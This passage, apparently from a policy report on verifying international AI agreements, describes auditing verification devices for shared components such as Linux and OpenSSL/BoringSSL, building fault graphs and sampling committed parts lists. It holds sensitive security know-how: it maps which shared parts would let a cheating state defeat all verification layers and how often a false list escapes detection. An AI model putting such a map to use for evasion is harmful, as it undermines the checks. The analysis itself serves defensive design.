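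Comparing behaviour is useful because design software can turn the same circuit description into different arrangements of gates. For example, two companies that both used Caliptra might have chips with different netlists. An auditor could make reference versions of Caliptra from its public code, but would need Arm's help to make one for a licensed Arm core.

These methods are far from routine use. Nearly all assume an error-free netlist, which inspectors can't expect from a real chip. Karadağ and colleagues also found no common benchmarks, so there is no reliable general figure for how often the methods find a reused block. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers. Most papers had published no tools or data to test, and most failed attempts lacked necessary material, so the low number reflects poor record-keeping more than false results.

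Most research on photographing chips is also about old technology, from 180 to 28 nanometres. The review found only four publications on the kind of transistor chip makers introduced around 2012, and none on the kind introduced around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that inspectors can't properly verify chips made with current processes. Government laboratories may be ahead of published research, but a treaty partner would have to trust their results.

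AI chips use far more advanced processes than most of those in the studies, but states could have the security chip in a network tap or power meter made with an older process, such as 90 or 40 nanometres. The chip would be slower, but both sides could inspect it.

The gateway device would use FPGAs, which inspectors could check in another way. Some researchers have identified IP cores directly from an FPGA's configuration file, without recovering a netlist. The published accuracy figures call for caution, though. One paper in the review claimed 100% accuracy in decoding such files after testing on a 3-bit adder, a circuit that adds very small numbers. Each side could avoid much of the decoding by giving inspectors the circuit's source code and letting them rebuild the configuration file from it.

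### Grouping components into code families

The auditor next groups related components into code families. In the invented system, treating OpenSSL and its fork BoringSSL as one family raises the number of parts common to all three layers from one to two, and changes the similarity of each pair:

| Pair | By name | By code family |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| A and C | 1/8 = 0.13 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
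| B and C | 1/7 = 0.14 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The similarity of A and C has more than doubled, though nothing about the devices has changed.

The higher figure is a reason to inspect the two libraries, but it doesn't prove that they share a flaw. BoringSSL still contained most, but not all, of the old OpenSSL flaws that Blessing and colleagues checked.

For a closer inspection, the auditor could list the functions that the devices use, find those that date from before the split, and compare the two libraries' current versions of each. If one library has dropped or rewritten a function, an old flaw in it is unlikely to affect both libraries. If the code is still nearly the same, experts should examine it as a shared part.

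Entries with the same name need a similar check. A, B and C all use Linux, but their versions and drivers may differ. A flaw in a driver that only C uses would not affect A or B, but a flaw in the memory management code might affect all three.

### Adding standards and design choices

The lists so far would not reveal a weakness like the one TEE.fail exploited, so the auditor should also list the standards and design choices behind each layer.

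In the invented system, the auditor might find that the maker of A's enclave does not claim to protect against physical attacks, even though the Prover controls the building. The auditor should then check whether B or C also relies on such an enclave in a part missing from its component list, such as the cluster that analyses its readings. Suppose neither does, so the enclave is a weakness of A alone.

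### Building the fault graph and ranking the risk groups

The auditor can now draw the fault graph. An AND gate joins the three layers. Within each layer, an OR gate joins the parts, because the auditor cautiously assumes that a flaw in any part defeats its layer.

OpenSSL and BoringSSL need special treatment. If the auditor merged them into one part, every new bug in OpenSSL would appear to defeat BoringSSL as well. If they stayed completely separate, the graph would hide any flaw they both inherited. The auditor can keep both and add a third item, "inherited flaw", that defeats either library. The graph then has 23 minimal risk groups:

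| Members | Risk groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One | Linux; an inherited flaw in the two libraries | 2 |
| Two | A flaw only in OpenSSL, plus one in BoringSSL, PyTorch or the GPU compiler | 3 |
| Three | One part found only in A, one found only in B and one found only in C | 18 |

Without the family step, Linux would have been the only risk group of one.

Ranking by size puts Linux and the inherited flaw first, but the auditor needs rough probabilities to decide which of the two deserves more attention. Suppose the Prover has a 3% chance of being able to exploit Linux, 0.5% for an inherited flaw and 2% for each other part. The Prover could then defeat all three layers about 3.6% of the time, mostly through Linux.

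These probabilities are guesses. Baker and colleagues mention more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities found in Linux in recent years, which is a reason to give Linux a higher probability than a small library, but not a way to calculate that probability. Records of past failures aren't enough to calculate it either. Zhai cites an estimate from Google that close to 37% of failures in its global storage system were truly correlated, but those were ordinary failures, not the work of a hostile state looking for a weak point.

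The auditor should repeat the ranking with different guesses. For example, an inherited flaw would move ahead of Linux if its probability were 5%. Parts that stay near the top whichever guesses are used should come first.

### Replacing, isolating or accepting each part

Linux would be hard to remove from C because PyTorch and GPU software depend heavily on it. B is a better candidate for removing it. Baker and colleagues point out that an operating system used only for verification could leave out many drivers, the graphical interface and other features, so a tap might run on something much smaller.

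Suppose B switches to an operating system that is unrelated to Linux but also has a 3% chance of an exploitable flaw. The Prover's chance of defeating all three layers falls from about 3.6% to 0.9%, even though the new system is no more secure than the old one. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the inherited flaw, so the experts would next work on the old code that OpenSSL and BoringSSL still share.

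Isolation can work when a shared part is too difficult to replace. For example, B could sign its readings on a separate small chip, so that a Linux flaw alone would not expose the signing key. The readings would have to reach the chip directly, because if they passed through Linux, the Prover could alter them first and the chip would sign false data. An AND gate in the fault graph would then join Linux and the signing chip, because the Prover would need a flaw in both.

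There are fewer options for a chip that is already in use. Baker and colleagues list revoking its keys, relying on checks that don't use the hardware, and retiring the chip.

The parties may decide to accept some shared parts because every alternative is worse. For each one, they should record the reason and name another check that doesn't depend on it, such as a whistleblower programme. Without this record, the next auditor might mistake a deliberate choice for an oversight.

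### Repeating the audit after updates

Replacing a part can create a new shared dependency. B's new operating system might come with its own copy of OpenSSL, or its maker might use the contractor that already tests C. The auditor has to repeat the comparison before anyone installs the replacement.

Hardware changes can have the same effect. Suppose the maker of C later buys a new graphics processor that contains the same root-of-trust block as A. A flaw in that block could then defeat A and C together, and the Prover would need only one more flaw, in any part of B.

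Settings matter as much as components in an audit. Zhai describes a major disruption at an Amazon data centre in Virginia caused by an incorrect configuration on a few network switches. The auditor should therefore repeat the audit when settings change. It should also be repeated when a company is taken over, an update key gets a new holder, or two libraries are found to have a common ancestor. To save time, the auditor can analyse only what has changed, as CloudCanary did for cloud services.

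Between audits, the parties need to know that a device is still the one they inspected. Ansari argues that this kind of hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible signs, because a device can't realistically be made tamper-proof against a state. Ansari compares this standard with the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear material.

### When rivals refuse to disclose their lists

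All of this assumes that the auditor can see the lists, and rival states may refuse to share them. They could use private set intersection instead, but it can't stop a state from submitting a false list. It also works only on plain sets of components, so the auditor would not learn how the components connect, which is needed to build a fault graph.

States could make false lists riskier by committing to them in advance and inspecting a random selection:

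1. Each maker writes a full component list for every type of device.
2. The maker adds a long random number to each list and publishes a hash of the two together. The hash doesn't reveal the list, but the maker can't change the list later without the hash giving it away.
3. The states run the private comparison on the same lists.
4. They pick some device types at random, with a method that neither side controls.
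5. The makers show inspectors the lists and random numbers for those types. The inspectors check the hashes, take real devices from the data centre and compare them with the lists. They also repeat the private comparison for those lists, to confirm that the makers used the same entries the first time.

The random number in the second step prevents a rival from guessing the list by hashing likely candidates and looking for a match.

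Inspectors must sample whole devices rather than entries from the maker's parts list. Checking random entries can confirm that listed parts exist, but it can't reveal a part the maker left out.

The chance of catching a lie depends on how many types of device there are. Suppose there are 40 types, one has a false parts list, and inspectors open ten types at random each year. They have a 25% chance of opening the type with the false list in any one year, and about a 76% chance of opening it at least once in five years. If an inspection reveals the part missing from the list only 60% of the time, the chance of catching the lie falls to 15% a year, or about 56% over five years. That may deter a state that fears being caught, but it's weak protection against one that needs to cheat only once.

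Other evidence can raise the odds of detecting a hidden circuit. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked in chip manufacturing. The interviewee explained that changing an existing chip's design requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would normally know about it. A maker who hid a circuit this way would have to worry about whistleblowers.

The IAEA also has inspectors check a nuclear facility's declared design, including during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest similar visits to AI data centres. Inspectors could likewise watch the assembly of taps and meters, when it is easier to see what goes inside them.

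Inspection results can also leak secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for what auditors may learn, from a single yes or no to unlimited detail. Reporting only "yes, the list is accurate" protects the maker's secrets best. But if the inspectors find a part that two layers share, somebody has to tell the makers which part it is so they know what to replace.

If a state still refuses, the safe choice is for the Verifier to treat the undisclosed device as if it shared every important part with the other layers. The device's layer might still catch violations, but the Verifier wouldn't count it as independent.

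### Whether a map of shared parts helps attackers

A finished audit would be valuable to an attacker. The invented system has ten differently named components, and the ranking would lead them to Linux and the old code in two cryptographic libraries. AI systems can now turn a known bug into a working attack within weeks, so knowing where to start could save an attacker a lot of time.

Harack and colleagues call the wider problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Baker and colleagues argue that experts can test a mechanism more thoroughly if its details are public, but that a Prover can use the same details to find ways of fooling it, especially if there wasn't enough time to make it fully secure. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

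Secrecy offers less protection against a Prover than against an outsider, because the devices are in the Prover's own data centres and it may be able to buy the same chips and take them apart. Some shared code can be identified without opening a device, as when researchers recognised Infineon's library from public keys alone. If the Verifier skips the audit to avoid creating a list of shared parts, a determined Prover might still compile one, and the Verifier would not know what was on it.

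A map of shared parts does the most harm when it describes installed chips that nobody can repair, and the least when engineers can still change the design. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. States that audited during development could remove many of the shared parts before an attacker had anything to target.

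They could also publish the parts of the audit that would help any software buyer, such as the records of code families. Attackers would learn little from these records that they can't already learn from public code. The exact code version in each device, the list of unrepaired flaws and the ranking are much more sensitive and should stay with a small group.

Deciding who belongs in that group is awkward because under a mutual agreement each state is also a Prover. A joint team that ranked the risk groups would show both governments the easiest way to defeat the checks on them. The states could instead check the component lists together and rank the risk groups separately. Each would then have its own ranking but less reason to warn the other about a shared flaw it found.
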